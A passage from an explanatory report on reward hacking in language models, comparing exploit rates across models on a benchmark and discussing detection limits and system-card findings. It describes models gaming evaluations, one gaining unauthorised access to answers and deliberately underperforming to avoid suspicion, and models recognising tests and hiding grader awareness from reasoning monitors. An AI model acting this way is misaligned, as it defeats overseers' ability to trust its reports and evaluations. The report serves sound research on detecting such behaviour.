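The closest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, which share an architecture and the same pretraining. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.1% to 2.6% and 10.0% to 18.5%. These intervals correspond to about 275 observations per model, or around two exploits for V3 and 38 for R1-Zero, so chance is not a credible explanation for the difference. The breakdown by type of task is less reliable. V3's reported rate is 0.4% to 0.8% in each of the four task families, but a single exploit among the 60 independently scored steps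 in a family would make the rate 1.7%.

Thaman cautions that this is an observational comparison of one pair of models whose whole post-training differed. He describes V3's post-training as focused on supervised examples, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that it also included reinforcement learning. Both models therefore had reinforcement learning, in different kinds and amounts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having it at all. R1-Zero also skipped the supervised training in which a model imitates good responses. Its higher rate might be due to the long training on programmed rewards or to the lack of good examples.

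The benchmark has a standard and a hard version of each task. The hard version offers the same shortcuts, but an honest solution takes a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The table lists nine of the models.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
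| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Among each developer's models, Thaman finds that the one trained with more emphasis on reinforcement learning for reasoning has the higher rate. The pattern is clearest for OpenAI, whose rates range from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3. For Anthropic, it depends on treating Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the reasoning model and the later Claude 4.5 models as examples of broader training. That classification is debatable, and without it the agreement among developers is weaker.

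All 13 models used exploits at least as often on the hard tasks as on the standard ones. For the Claude 4.5 models, the individual increases are too small to be statistically significant. The pattern fits the LeetCode experiment, in which exploits were most advantageous when honest solutions were hard to produce. A model that used no exploits on easy tasks may therefore still use them on tasks near the limit of its ability.

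Protecting the evaluation better, through changes such as restricting access to files and checking outputs more strictly, lowered the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in the share of tasks solved. This remedy has no simple equivalent for a learned reward, because engineers cannot block access to errors in the network's scoring the way they can block access to a file.

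### Fewer exploits or better-hidden ones

Anthropic's models are the best evidence against a steady rise in gaming. Their exploit rate on standard tasks rose from 0.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 to 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then fell to zero for both Claude 4.5 models, which also solved more of the tasks. More capable models evidently do not always visibly misbehave more, and developers can presumably train some of this misbehaviour away.

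The fall is not universal. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026. Højmark and colleagues recount that the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

A low observed rate can also mean that the evaluator misses more exploits. Suppose a model games 10% of its tasks and the evaluator detects 70% of those cases, for an observed rate of 7%. If the observed rate for the next model is 3%, the true rate may have dropped to about 4% with detection unchanged, or it may still be 10% with the evaluator detecting only 30% of cases.

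Thaman checked 50 runs that the benchmark's software had not flagged and found no exploits. But if 2% of such runs contained an exploit, a sample of 50 would still have a 36% chance of containing none, so he treats the reported rates as lower bounds.

Models often give themselves away in their written reasoning, though not reliably. Among the models in the benchmark that show their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, typically presented as a matter of efficiency. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss the other 28%. In the o3 study, two checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30% and 32% of transcripts on tests designed to provoke it. Those two figures are nearly the same, whereas the experiments with invented documents found a large change over the run. (An earlier study by two of the same researchers did find that such reasoning increased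 during the run.)

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, contain more direct signs of concealment. Højmark and colleagues summarise three of them from 2026:

- Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
- For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activations found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it.
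- Claude Fable 5 had different internal representations for environments that were easier or harder to exploit, and this difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

Only the first of these is misconduct. A model can represent its grader and still do the work honestly. The findings for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 show that a model can take account of its grader without any sign of this in its text, so the absence of suspicious reasoning is weak evidence that a model isn't gaming. The descriptions don't establish whether the rewards in these runs were learned, programmed or mixed.

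Tests for reward-seeking face the same problem. Højmark and colleagues describe models that recognised a conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the user's preference for that reason. One model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward it for doing so. An evaluator who looked only at the choice would have counted this as good behaviour. The invented documents are meant to avoid this problem, but the researchers are unsure whether the method will keep working on more capable models. Those models might notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

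### Comparing one release with the next

The model, the data, the reward and the amount of training usually all change between releases. If o3 exploits evaluations more often than GPT-4o, the cause could be longer reinforcement learning, greater ability, a different mix of tasks or rewards with more loopholes. The Claude 4.5 models' low exploit rates are equally hard to explain. Anthropic may have repaired its training environments, penalised visible exploits or made other changes that happened to help. Only the repairs would have given the models less to exploit during training.

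Developers also decide which results to publish. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that a system card is an authoritative source on which tests a developer says it ran, but is not independent evidence that one model is safer than another. A developer that stops a run because of gaming may never mention it, which would make gaming look rarer than it is. Outside evaluators introduce the opposite bias when they report the most striking cases they find. *EvalSafetyGap* therefore treats METR's published cases as examples under particular conditions, not as estimates of how common the behaviour is.

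Evidence about learned rewards is especially limited. The most detailed measurements in large models concern programmed rewards or an undisclosed mixture of rewards, partly because software can detect exploits in code, while someone has to judge whether a flattering answer or a padded explanation is really worse.
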